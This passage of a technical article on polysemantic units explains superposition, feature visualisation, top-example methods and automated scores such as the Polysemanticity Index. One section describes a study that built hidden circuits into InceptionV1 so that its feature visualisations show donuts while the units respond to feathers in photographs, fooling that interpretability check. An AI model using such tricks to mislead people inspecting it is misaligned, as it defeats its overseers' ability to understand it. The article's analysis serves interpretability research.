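where λ depends on the total capacity available. More important features get a full dimension, and less important ones get none. For a feature that is active with probability p and then uniformly distributed around zero, k = 1.8/p. If p is 0.1, features share when their importance is between 12% and 100% of λ. If p is 0.01, the range starts at about 1% of λ. If p is 0.6 or more, no features share.

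The two toy models differ in how many features interfere with one another. In the model by Elhage and colleagues, features often form small separate groups, such as pairs, and don't interfere with features outside their group. In the model by Scherlis and colleagues, all the features that interfere with others form a single large group, so each unit mixes many of them. The number of unrelated things a unit responds to may therefore depend on the network's design and task, as well as on how few units the network has for its features.

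### Sharing by accident

Polysemanticity can arise even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue that random initial weights can cause it. The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* demonstrates this in a network like the one above, but with at least as many units in the middle layer as features. Each input contains exactly one feature, and the loss penalizes the total activation of the middle layer.

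The penalty makes each feature end up on a single unit. Let w be the size of one of the weights of feature i, and c the strength of the penalty. If we ignore interference from other features and some constants, w changes at the rate

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − c

The first term is proportional to the weight, and the penalty is the same for every weight. Large weights therefore grow while small ones shrink to zero, until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

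In a network with n features and m units, two given features have their largest initial weight on the same unit with probability 1/m. In half of these cases the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and only the one with the larger weight stays on the unit. In the other half the signs are opposite, the final ReLU hides the interference, and both features stay. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so we should expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic units. Experiments with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 units agreed with this formula, which predicts 64 polysemantic units for the smallest network and 4 for the largest. Some features therefore shared a unit by accident even when there were sixteen units per feature.

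It's doubtful how far this applies to InceptionV1. The features in the experiment never occur together, so sharing a unit doesn't increase the loss. If they sometimes did, the loss would favor separate units, and the report doesn't test how often they would still share one. The pairs that do still share a unit also have opposite signs, so one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative. Unit 4e:55 can't be negative, and both cats and cars activate it strongly. The car circuit also fits poorly, because this mechanism concentrates a feature on one unit, whereas the car signal is spread over several.

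Lecomte and colleagues also find that noise in the units can cause accidental sharing, so other versions of the mechanism may fit better. A penalty that causes features to share a unit by chance can also stop them from overlapping because there are too few units for them. Elhage and colleagues added the same kind of penalty to their toy models and found that it removed superposition but raised the loss.

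### Polysemantic units without superposition

A layer can also have polysemantic units because its features are at right angles to each other but not lined up with the units. Suppose there are two features, "cat" and "car", and two units with activations

A = 0.71 cat + 0.71 car

B = 0.71 cat − 0.71 car

Both units depend on both features, even though two units are enough to represent two features without overlap. Calculating 0.71(A + B) gives back "cat", and 0.71(A − B) gives back "car". Shi and colleagues use a rotation like this to argue that superposition should be defined by the overlap between directions rather than by the responses of units. A ReLU after each unit would cut off B when it is negative, and it also pushes training to line features up with the units. This pressure may be too weak to line up every feature, particularly if the computation benefits from mixing them.

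Another possibility is that networks encode features non-linearly rather than as directions. If features are directions, doubling all the activations in a layer should make every feature stronger without changing which features are present. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports that scaling the activations of one layer of InceptionV1 changes what later layers represent. A unit might then mean one thing when weakly active and another when strongly active. Elhage and colleagues suspect that non-linear codes are generally inefficient for neural networks, and simple linear readings recover a great deal of information from trained networks. Non-linear codes may therefore explain some polysemantic units, but probably not most.

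A network could even represent objects without separate features. For example, three units can label eight objects with the binary numbers from 000 to 111. Each unit is then active for four objects that may have nothing in common, because it represents a digit of the label rather than a property of the objects. Theoretical constructions of this kind often need extremely precise weights, so training is unlikely to find them. A similar code is more plausible when a network has to memorise a lot of data with little structure.

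Finally, a unit may seem polysemantic only because nobody has recognised what its inputs share. For example, Cammarata proposes that the inputs that activate 4e:55 share a V-shaped contour. In language models, the inputs can simply share a word that has several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that earlier work on superposition had not examined this confound.

### Which concepts should share a unit

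Superposition makes the most specific prediction about which concepts share. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models in which some features always appeared together and others never did. Features that appeared together got directions at right angles where possible. With less room, their directions moved close together, and with still less, the network represented only their combination. Features that never appeared together tended to interfere, mostly by pointing in opposite directions. (For sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to separate mixed features, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives the reverse, with mixing between features that often occur together.)

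The other causes should produce different results. In this table, the entries for superposition and accidental sharing follow from the toy models, and the rest are inferences from how each cause works.

| Cause | Concepts that share a unit | After retraining with new random weights | In a wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Moderately important ones that rarely appear together | Similar groups | Less sharing |
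| Accidental sharing | Random pairs | Different pairs | Less sharing, but some even when units outnumber features |
| Features not lined up with units | Any | Probably different groups | No clear change |
| Non-linear code | Any that differ in strength or in the activity of other units | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Binary-like code | Large, arbitrary sets | Probably different sets | No clear prediction |
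| Unrecognised common property | Everything with the property | Similar groups, if the property is useful | Little change |

Retraining a network several times would therefore help distinguish superposition from accidental sharing. It would also show whether comparing networks is a good way to find polysemantic units. Elhage and colleagues point out that such comparisons would work if features were grouped at random, but their results suggest that the same features tend to be grouped together.

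Retraining can't distinguish superposition from an unrecognised common property, because both would produce similar groups of concepts each time. Telling them apart requires checking how often the concepts appear together and whether new objects with the proposed property also activate the unit.

Unit 4e:55 only partly fits the superposition account. Cat faces and car fronts probably don't appear together often, so the account would expect them to share a unit. But the unit also responds to cat legs, which often appear in the same photographs as cat faces. The toy model would keep these two features apart if it had enough capacity. The unit may be able to combine them because each copy of it responds at its own position in the image, and a face and a leg rarely appear at the same position. The toy model has no positions, so it can't be used to test whether features that share a unit must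 rarely appear in the same photograph or only rarely in the same place.

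## What a unit's strongest images and synthetic images can show

Researchers need to know what else activates unit 4e:55 before they can tell whether cats and cars share it for a reason. They usually start with feature visualisation and the unit's top examples, which are the photographs that activate it most strongly. Both are good for suggesting what a unit detects but are much weaker evidence that it detects nothing else.

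### Collecting the top examples

To collect top examples, a researcher runs the network on every image in a dataset, sorts the images by the unit's activation, and looks at the first few. A channel has one activation per position, so the researcher ranks images by either the maximum or the average. The maximum favours images with one strong match, while the average favours images filled with the pattern.

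Photographs show an object together with everything that usually accompanies it. Olah gives the example of unit 4b:409, which responds most strongly to photographs of dog heads. The unit might detect whole heads, snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads, and in each case the same photographs would activate it most strongly.

The first few images can also be too uniform to show everything a unit responds to. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit whose top nine images all show human faces, although it also responds to the faces of a cat and a lion. Another unit responds to flowers, but its top nine images contain none.

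### Optimising an image

Feature visualisation produces an image in five steps:

1. Start with random noise.
2. Run the network on the image x and read off the unit's activation, f(x).
3. Calculate the gradient ∂f/∂x, which gives the effect on the activation of a small change to each pixel.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation: x ← x + η ∂f/∂x, where η sets the size of the step.
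5. Repeat from step 2.

Optimising an image only to activate a unit produces noisy, high-frequency patterns that activate it strongly but don't occur in real photographs. *Feature Visualization* describes three kinds of remedy. The first is to blur the image or penalise differences between neighbouring pixels. The second is to randomly shift, rotate or rescale the image before each step, which favours patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. The third is to restrict the search to images that resemble the output of a second model trained on photographs. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it can be unclear which parts come from the unit and which from the second model.

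Synthetic images have an advantage over photographs because the optimisation adds things that raise the activation, rather than things that merely accompany them. The synthetic image for 4b:409 combines a snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which favours the dog-head interpretation.

The five steps do not require the result to be a possible view of an object. The objective for a channel usually combines the activations of its copies at all positions, so an image can score well by having a left profile in one place and a right profile in another. This may be why the optimised image for InceptionV1's pose-invariant dog-head unit has an impossible shape. For a polysemantic unit, the same process could merge a cat's whiskers with the front of a car. An impossible mixture is therefore compatible with both pose invariance and polysemanticity, and the viewer has to judge whether its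 parts belong to one kind of object.

### Getting several images for one unit

A single optimised image often shows only one of the things that activate a unit. *Feature Visualization* therefore optimises several images together and rewards them for differing. For each image, it calculates a table called a Gram matrix, whose entry for channels i and j of a layer is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₓ,ᵧ layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

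The entry is large when the two channels are active in the same places. It doesn't record where those places are, so moving an object across the picture doesn't count as a difference. The diversity term adds up the cosine similarity between the matrices of every pair of images, with a minus sign:

C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a cat activates a unit at 10 and a car activates it at c, and that the optimisation maximises the sum of two images' activations plus the diversity term λC. Two nearly identical cats have a similarity of 1, which C subtracts once for each order of the pair, so they score 20 − 2λ. If the cat and the car have no active channels in common, their similarity is 0 and they score 10 + c. The optimisation therefore favours the mixed pair if c is above 10 − 2λ, which is 8 when λ = 1 and 2 when λ = 4. It can miss a second cause of activation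 when λ is small, but raising λ can also bring in things that hardly activate the unit. *Feature Visualization* reports that a diversity term can introduce unrelated artefacts, such as eyes.

The extra images can also correct a first impression. The single optimised image for unit 143 of mixed4a looks like the top of a dog's head. Some of the diverse images have no eyes, and one has curves that bend the other way, which suggests the unit mostly detects fur texture. Its dataset examples support this, and include a spoon with a similar colour and texture.

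The diverse images for 4e:55 show cats, foxes and cars separately, so the unit does not need a cat and a car together. A single blended image could not rule that out. The separate images may still share some less obvious property, which is a matter of interpretation. For a pose-invariant unit, the diversity term might separate the left and right profiles, but it might equally produce two left profiles with different fur.

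In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) get different synthetic images by changing the starting point of the optimisation. For a hidden unit in a version of AlexNet, they take the 1,000 images or patches, out of 50,000 images, that activate it most strongly. They use the activations each one produces in a layer of the network to place similar images close together on a two-dimensional map. A clustering algorithm divides the map into k groups. They average the 15 images nearest the centre of each group and start the optimisation from this average instead of noise.

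For the network's "convertible" output unit, this method produces cars in different colours and cars seen from the front and from behind, so it can reveal tolerance to pose. One hidden unit is harder to interpret because its top images show turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it might detect "something underwater", but it might also respond to several distinct things, or the groups might have been too coarse to separate its cases. Two other techniques for tracing what activated the unit did not settle the question.

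The number of synthetic images doesn't show how many kinds of input activate a unit, because Nguyen and colleagues choose the number of groups, k, by hand and the method makes one image per group. Optimisation can also reach the same result from different starting points. In one case, it produced a yellow dog both when it started from a white photocopier and when it started from a truck. Getting the same picture repeatedly is therefore weak evidence that only one kind of input activates the unit.

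### Seven lines of evidence for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues used these pictures and other evidence to make seven arguments that certain units in InceptionV1 detect curves. They consider these arguments a general toolkit for testing what a unit does. The last column of this table is an inference from how each argument works.

| Line of evidence | What they found | Can it reveal a second, unrelated cause? |
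|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualisation | Optimised images reliably contain curves | Only if diverse images or different starting points bring it out |
| 2. Dataset examples | Strong activations come from curves at the expected orientation, moderate ones from imperfect or tilted curves | Yes, if the cause is in the dataset and among the images inspected |
| 3. Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the units only near the expected orientation, and lines and sharp corners don't activate them strongly | Only if someone thinks of drawing it |
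| 4. Joint tuning | When a photograph rotates, the response passes to the next detector | Only if the chosen photographs include it |
| 5. Implementation | The weights from earlier units form a curve-detecting algorithm | Yes, if the weights that matter for it are understood |
| 6. Use | Later units for circles, spirals and other curved shapes use the detectors as expected | Indirectly, if an unrelated later unit also uses them |
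| 7. Handwritten weights | A version with weights set by hand largely imitates the original | Yes, wherever the two versions respond differently to the same image |

Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause in the weights, but they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. They concede that the seven arguments don't fully exclude a second cause, and conclude only that other stimuli must be rare or cause weaker activations.

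For units that detect whole objects, some of these tests take much more work, because a three-dimensional model is harder to make than a drawing of a curve. Olah and colleagues expect arguments based on weights to remain easy to apply. But the dog-head circuit showed that adding two related cases looks much the same in the weights as adding two unrelated ones.

### Top examples that change with the dataset

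A unit can look monosemantic because the dataset contains only one of the things that activate it. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found a case of this in a language model. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as the activation of a unit. They compared each unit's top examples across four collections, with 624,712 sentences in all.

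The Quora questions that activated unit 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Someone who had only one of these collections could have reported a single, clear meaning for the unit.

To check how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were a unit's top examples or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples, compared with 14% of the random sets. The 25 units they examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections.

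But both annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in the layer. So in BERT, a consistent theme among a unit's top examples doesn't show that the unit is more meaningful than an arbitrary combination of units. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain that similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest out in a given direction differ between collections.

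They did not test image networks. The illusion may be weaker there, since *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions in InceptionV1 often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. Still, a dataset without cars would hide part of what 4e:55 responds to, as would one without dogs in profile for the dog-head unit. Testing on several datasets reduces this risk.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

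Synthetic images don't depend on a dataset in this way, but they can be unrelated to how a unit treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, deliberately built such units into InceptionV1. Suppose F is a unit that detects feathers and D a unit that detects donuts. They add a classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and combine the three in a new unit A:

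B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

The constant k is very large. For a photograph, E = 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E = 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues used this circuit to scramble the visualisations of the whole last layer. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the circuit's classifier was right 99.49% of the time. In ResNet-50, they gave all 512 units of a layer nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy. The second method works because synthetic images usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do. The added units stay inactive until activations exceed the range that photographs produce.

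Nobody is likely to have tampered with a network that researchers train themselves, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. For each class's output unit, they compared the activations that its feature visualisation produced in earlier layers with those that photographs of the class produced. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

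They conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images, and recommend them for exploring hypotheses but not for confirming them. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a test of output units only. A unit in the middle of the network has fewer layers before it, and its visualisation might do better or worse on the same test. But the result weakens the argument that whatever appears in an optimised image must also be what activates the unit in a photograph.

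Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing the locations and values of a function's maximum and minimum is not enough to predict the rest of it. For any neural network unit, another possible unit has the same extremes but behaves very differently in between. One can't even be sure, from the extremes alone, whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that predictions about trained units usually fail.

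### Looking at the whole range of activations

Most of a unit's activations are far below its maximum, and weaker activations can have different causes from the strongest ones, as they did in the toy models of superposition. The number of top images to inspect is also arbitrary, and *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists threshold instability among the method's weaknesses.

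Researchers can also divide the images into bands by activation and inspect a random sample from each. For a polysemantic unit, this may reveal a second cause of activation that never appears among the strongest images. For a unit with partial tolerance to pose, the middle bands may contain views of the same object that activate it less strongly, although measuring the response as an object turns is a more direct test.

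The samples have to be large to catch rare causes. If a second cause accounts for a share q of the images in a band, a random sample of n images misses it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For a cause behind 1% of the images, a sample needs 299 images to have a 95% chance of including at least one example. Ten bands would require about 3,000 images per unit, or 21 million for a network with 7,000 units. Weak activations are also harder to interpret. A tilted curve may activate a curve detector moderately because it resembles the curve the unit detects, not because the unit has a second meaning.

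When the data is text, counting words can replace some of the reading. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each of four text collections into five bands by activation and counted how often each word appeared in each band. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of unit-word pairs rose or fell steadily across the bands, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections. These pairs are better candidates for a stable meaning than a theme in one set of top examples. Photographs must be labeled before their contents can be counted this way.

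### Can people predict which image activates a unit?

One way to measure what example images teach people is to ask them to predict a unit's response to a new photograph. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on InceptionV1. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel very strongly or very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from the top of the channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and chose which would activate the channel more.

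The ten participants in the first experiment were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with feature visualisations. Guessing would give 50%. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, experts did no better than lay people. Showing only one strongly activating photograph, instead of nine strongly and nine weakly activating ones, reduced accuracy from 91% to 73%.

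Borowski and colleagues observed that channels with diverse reference images seemed among the harder ones, so both polysemantic and pose-invariant units could look difficult. A high score doesn't rule out polysemanticity either, because someone who sees cats and cars among the references can match a new cat to those cats without knowing why the cars are there.

The high scores also depend on using extreme images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80%, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two networks, they repeated the test with less extreme query images, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of activations. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile,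 where participants who saw feature visualisations scored close to chance. Units that were easy to predict with the most extreme images were not always easy to predict with less extreme ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether this harder test was unfair, since the references and queries might activate a unit for different reasons. They argue against this because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. But a unit that responds to both cats and cars could have the same kind of distribution if each produces a wide range of activations. The drop in accuracy might therefore come partly from causes that the reference images don't show. They estimate that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, even without sampling the whole range of activations.

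*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin and Goetschalckx, 2026) later tested whether people could predict where in a new image a feature would be active, and whether they could accurately describe what it represents. The study analysed 13,400 responses from 377 participants about six vision transformers. Features of the four general-purpose models, including CLIP and DINOv3, were less interpretable than those of supervised models of the same size. The two tasks produced similar rankings. The description task comes closer to testing for polysemanticity than choosing between two photographs does, because participants have to put into words what a feature represents.

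## Scoring how many concepts a unit responds to

Asking people to describe thousands of units one by one is too slow, so researchers have looked for scores that a computer can calculate. Several of these scores start from the same top examples that a person would inspect. The examples should fall into separate groups, such as cats and cars, if the unit is polysemantic, and into a single group if it is monosemantic.

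### From top examples to a silhouette score

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Collect the image patches that activate the unit most strongly.
2. Run each patch through a second network, which turns it into a list of numbers called an embedding. One option is CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, because pictures with similar content get similar embeddings.
3. Divide the embeddings into clusters of similar patches.
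4. Score how well separated the clusters are.

A common score for the last step is the silhouette. For one patch, let a be its mean distance to the other patches in its cluster, and b its mean distance to the patches in the nearest other cluster. Then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

If a patch is on average 0.2 away from its own cluster and 0.5 away from the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.5 = 0.6. The silhouette is close to 1 for a patch deep inside a compact, isolated cluster, 0 for a patch on the border between two clusters, and negative for a patch closer to another cluster than to its own. The unit's score is the average silhouette of all its patches.

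The silhouette compares clusters with each other, so it can't be calculated for a single cluster, which is the hypothesis that a unit responds to only one kind of input. A clustering algorithm will also divide the patches even if there is no gap between them. Suppose the embeddings are spread evenly along a line, as they might be for photographs of a head at every angle from left to right profile. Cutting the line in the middle gives an average silhouette of about 0.63, higher than in the example above. A silhouette is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what value to expect when there are no clusters.

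### The Polysemanticity Index

Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, try to provide this comparison and add two checks on what the clusters mean. For each unit, they embed the 50 top patches with CLIP and divide them into two, three, four or five clusters, whichever gives the highest average silhouette. They then calculate three quantities:

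- Separation (S) is the average silhouette, or zero if it is negative.
- Class alignment (Q) measures how well the clusters match the class labels of the images. It is 2·I(y; l)/(H(y) + H(l)), where H(y) and H(l) measure how varied the class labels and the cluster labels are, and I(y; l) measures how much one reveals about the other. Q is 1 if one cluster contains only tabby cats and the other only sports cars. If each of two equal clusters contains five classes of its own in equal numbers, Q is 0.46.
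- Distinctness (D) measures how clearly each cluster can be named. Gupta and Kumar compare the cluster's average embedding with CLIP's embeddings of 1,602 short texts, which combine 267 concepts with six templates. They subtract the second-best match from the best one and average this gap over the clusters.

All three can be above zero by chance, so Gupta and Kumar also calculate each one on 20 randomised versions of the data. If these have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the calibrated value is

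1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z = (observed value − μ)/σ

Each calibrated value is 0.5 for a result at chance and approaches 1 for a result far above chance. The Polysemanticity Index is the product of the three calibrated values, so a unit at chance on all three scores 0.5³ = 0.125.

A polysemantic unit responds to *unrelated* things, but none of the three quantities measures how unrelated the clusters are. The silhouette depends only on the ratio of the distances, so distances of 0.02 and 0.05 give the same silhouette, 0.6, as distances of 0.2 and 0.5. Q is as high for two breeds of dog as for cats and cars, if each cluster has its own class. D is calculated for each cluster separately, so two clusters that both clearly match "dog" would score well. D can also be low for a cluster with an obvious meaning, if its two best matches are different templates for the same concept.

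### Why random rotations cannot represent "no clusters"

To randomise the data for Q, Gupta and Kumar shuffle the cluster labels, which breaks any link between clusters and classes. For S, they apply a random rotation to all of a unit's embeddings at once. But a rotation moves the embeddings without changing how they lie relative to each other. If zᵢ and zⱼ are two embeddings and R is the rotation, then

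(Rzᵢ)·(Rzⱼ) = zᵢ·(RᵀR)zⱼ = zᵢ·zⱼ

because RᵀR is the identity for any rotation. All distances remain the same, and so does the silhouette of any clustering. If the original patches form two tight clusters, the rotated ones do too.

The 20 rotated versions therefore all have the same silhouette as the original. The observed value equals μ, so z is 0 (Gupta and Kumar add a small constant to σ, which avoids dividing by zero). The calibrated separation is then 0.5 for every unit, however its patches are arranged, so the index could never exceed 0.5 and separation would not affect how units rank. If the clustering algorithm starts from random positions, it may find slightly different clusters each time, but this would only add noise.

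The results that Gupta and Kumar report don't fit this. They tested the index on the last two stages of ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, using images from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. This table gives the probability that a real unit scores higher than a randomised one, where 0.5 means that the score can't tell them apart:

| Score | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
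| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| Separation only | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| Class alignment only | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| Distinctness only | 0.820 | 0.874 |

(The paper's text also gives 0.599 for the full index in layer4, but this looks like a misprint, since the introduction says approximately 0.99.)

With the rotations described in the paper, separation alone should score about 0.5, so the reported 0.960 and 1.000 must come from a different calculation. The code may have rotated each patch independently, which would scatter the patches in random directions. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the silhouette would be close to zero. Almost any real set of patches would have a higher silhouette, including the patches of a unit that detects only dog faces. A better comparison would draw random points from a single cloud with the same average and spread as the real embeddings,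 and cluster them in the same way.

Even with a better comparison, the table would only show that real units differ from randomised ones. In layer4, nearly all real units score above the randomised ones, and presumably some of them are monosemantic, so an index above chance is poor evidence that a particular unit is polysemantic. Testing whether the index can identify polysemantic units would require units whose number of concepts is already known.

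### Depth and patch swaps

Gupta and Kumar found that the median unit in layer4 scored higher than three quarters of the units in layer3, and they concluded that polysemanticity increases with depth. But two of the index's three components depend on class labels and names, and later layers have more units that respond to things with names. The highest-scoring units in layer3 responded to textures and patterns such as fur, stripes and latticework, while those in layer4 responded to dog faces, car wheels and bird wings. The index could therefore rise with depth even if the number of unrelated things each unit responds to stayed the same.

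Two units in layer4 illustrate the distinction the index is meant to make. Channel 1680 has a high index, and its patches split 54 to 46 between column-like structures and foliage. Channel 1721 responds to dog faces. Its patches form minor clusters by pose, but its index is lower because D is low. A pose-tolerant unit should have a lower index, but the formula for D doesn't guarantee this. D may be low here because "dog" competes with the names of several breeds, rather than because the clusters show the same thing.

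Gupta and Kumar also edited images to check whether the clusters affect the unit's activation. For ten high-scoring units in layer4, they replaced the most strongly activating patch of an image with another patch. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by an average of 0.15, relative to the unit's typical range. A patch from the unit's other cluster or from an unrelated unit lowered it significantly. Changes elsewhere in the image did not produce a similar increase.

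They take this as confirmation that the clusters cause the unit to activate, but the drop with the other cluster is puzzling, because a unit that responds to either cats or cars should stay active when a car replaces a cat. The surroundings may explain the drop, since a car patch in a photograph of a cat lacks the rest of the car. A clearer test of whether each cluster activates the unit by itself would be to paste patches from each one onto a neutral background and compare them with patches that the unit doesn't respond to.

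### Clustering by what the unit receives

The index relies on CLIP to decide which patches are similar, and CLIP may group them by properties that the unit ignores. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, uses the studied network's own weights instead. If h is the list of numbers that a unit receives and w is its list of weights, the neuron embedding multiplies them entry by entry:

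e = h ⊙ w = (h₁w₁, h₂w₂, …)

Adding up these entries is the first step in calculating the unit's activation, so the neuron embedding shows where the activation came from. (Clustering by contribution vectors applies the same idea to image networks.)

In this invented example, a unit has the weights (1, 1, 0, 0), and all three inputs add up to 3:

| Input | Received, h | Neuron embedding, e |
|---|---|---|
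| A | 3, 0, 5, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| B | 3, 0, 0, 5 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |
| C | 0, 3, 5, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 0 |

Foote measures distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity. In the numbers the unit receives, A is closer to C (0.26) than to B (0.74), because A and C share a large third entry, but the unit gives that entry a weight of zero. Between neuron embeddings, the distance is 0 for A and B and 1 for A and C, which matches what activated the unit.

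Foote applied this to GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. For each unit, he collected up to 100 examples that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. He took the first 100 he found, rather than the strongest, to include more varied behaviour. An algorithm then merged the examples into clusters, stopping at a distance threshold of 0.5. Using a threshold allows a unit to have just one cluster, which the silhouette doesn't allow.

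Neuron embeddings gave tighter and better-separated clusters than the unit's input values alone. The median distance was 0.21 instead of 0.31 within clusters, and 0.73 instead of 0.63 between them. This doesn't prove the clusters are more accurate, and Foote's evidence for this is anecdotal. But the method did reveal behaviour that people could easily miss. In one unit, examples of the main behaviour outnumbered those of a second by almost 50 to 1, so a random sample of 50 examples would miss the second behaviour more than a third of the time.

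Foote proposes measuring a unit's polysemanticity by the number of clusters its neuron embeddings form and the distances between examples. Both measures reflect different routes to activation, which need not be different concepts. The dog-head unit in InceptionV1 receives left and right profiles from different earlier units, so its embeddings for the two profiles would probably form separate clusters, as the embeddings for cats and cars might in unit 4e:55.

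### Predicting how well people would do

Another approach automates the human experiments, in which participants chose which of two photographs activates a unit more. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with the Machine Interpretability Score, which uses DreamSim, a measure of image similarity fitted to human judgements.

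Let E₊ be the reference images that activate the unit strongly and E₋ those that activate it weakly. Let q₊ and q₋ be the two new photographs, and let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a photograph and a set of references. Then

Δ₊ = s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)

Δ₋ = s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)

p = 1/(1 + e^(−α(Δ₊ − Δ₋)))

Here p is the predicted probability of a correct choice, and α is a constant fitted to a small share of the human data. The score is the average of p over 20 such choices.

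Zimmermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.80 between the score and people's responses for 767 units in the 2023 experiments, close to the 0.82 they estimate as the limit given the noise in the human data. They then used the score to predict which 42 untested units in each of two networks would be easiest to interpret and which 42 would be hardest, and responses from 236 new participants confirmed the prediction. Simpler measures had not worked as well. In the earlier study, they found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit is active and how easily people can interpret it.

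The automated score made it possible to compare more than 70 million units in 835 networks. InceptionV1 had the highest interpretability score, and networks that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). Among convolutional and linear layers, wider ones scored higher. Superposition would predict this if extra units reduce sharing, but other differences between layers could also be responsible. Scores also rose with depth through most of the network. A unit with several clear, nameable clusters could score high on both this measure and the Polysemanticity Index, so both can be higher in later layers without contradiction.

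Polysemanticity lowers the score by mixing concepts among the references. Suppose two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.6 and any other two have 0.2. If all the references in E₊ show cats, a new cat gets Δ₊ = 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. If half of them show cars, the average similarity falls to 0.4, and Δ₊ is 0.2. But left and right profiles of a dog can lower the score in the same way if DreamSim gives them a low similarity. Using the most similar reference instead of the average would give the new cat the same score with or without the cars, since it would match one of the cats equally well.

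### Judgements by a language model, and kurtosis

A model that can describe images could in principle judge relatedness directly. Dravid and colleagues used GPT-5.4 in this way to study how units change as networks grow. They focused on "Rosetta Neurons", units in separately trained networks that respond alike to the same inputs. They identified these by finding pairs of units that correlate more strongly with each other than with any other unit of the two networks.

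The number of these shared units grew more slowly than the networks did, following a power law with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many units therefore has three to five times as many shared ones. The image network DINOv3 was an exception and showed no clear trend.

For image networks, Dravid and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a unit's top 20 images, with maps of where the unit was active, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As networks grew, GPT-5.4 rated a rising share of the Rosetta units as monosemantic, and a falling share of the others. Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which important features increasingly get their own units, while less important ones still share units, in combinations that differ between networks. But networks may instead tend to mix the same features, as in the toy models of superposition. A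 polysemantic unit could then also have a match in another network, so a match alone doesn't show that a unit is monosemantic.

To test how much GPT-5.4 understood about a unit, they showed it ten new images, five of which strongly activated the unit. It classified 79% of the images correctly, versus 50% for guessing, but identified only 70% of the activating ones. This tests whether GPT-5.4 can predict activations, not whether it correctly distinguishes monosemantic from polysemantic units. Whether it classifies a unit as monosemantic also depends on what counts as a single feature. The instructions allowed abstract features and patterns without an obvious name, so it might classify 4e:55 as monosemantic if it detected a shape that cats and cars share.

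For language models, Dravid and colleagues used kurtosis instead. They compared each unit's output weights with the vector that the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, which gives one similarity per token. The excess kurtosis of these similarities sᵥ, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, is

average of ((sᵥ − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3

The score is zero when a unit's activations follow a bell curve and large when a few tokens produce activations far from the rest. The average score rose with model size for Rosetta units and stayed near zero for other units.

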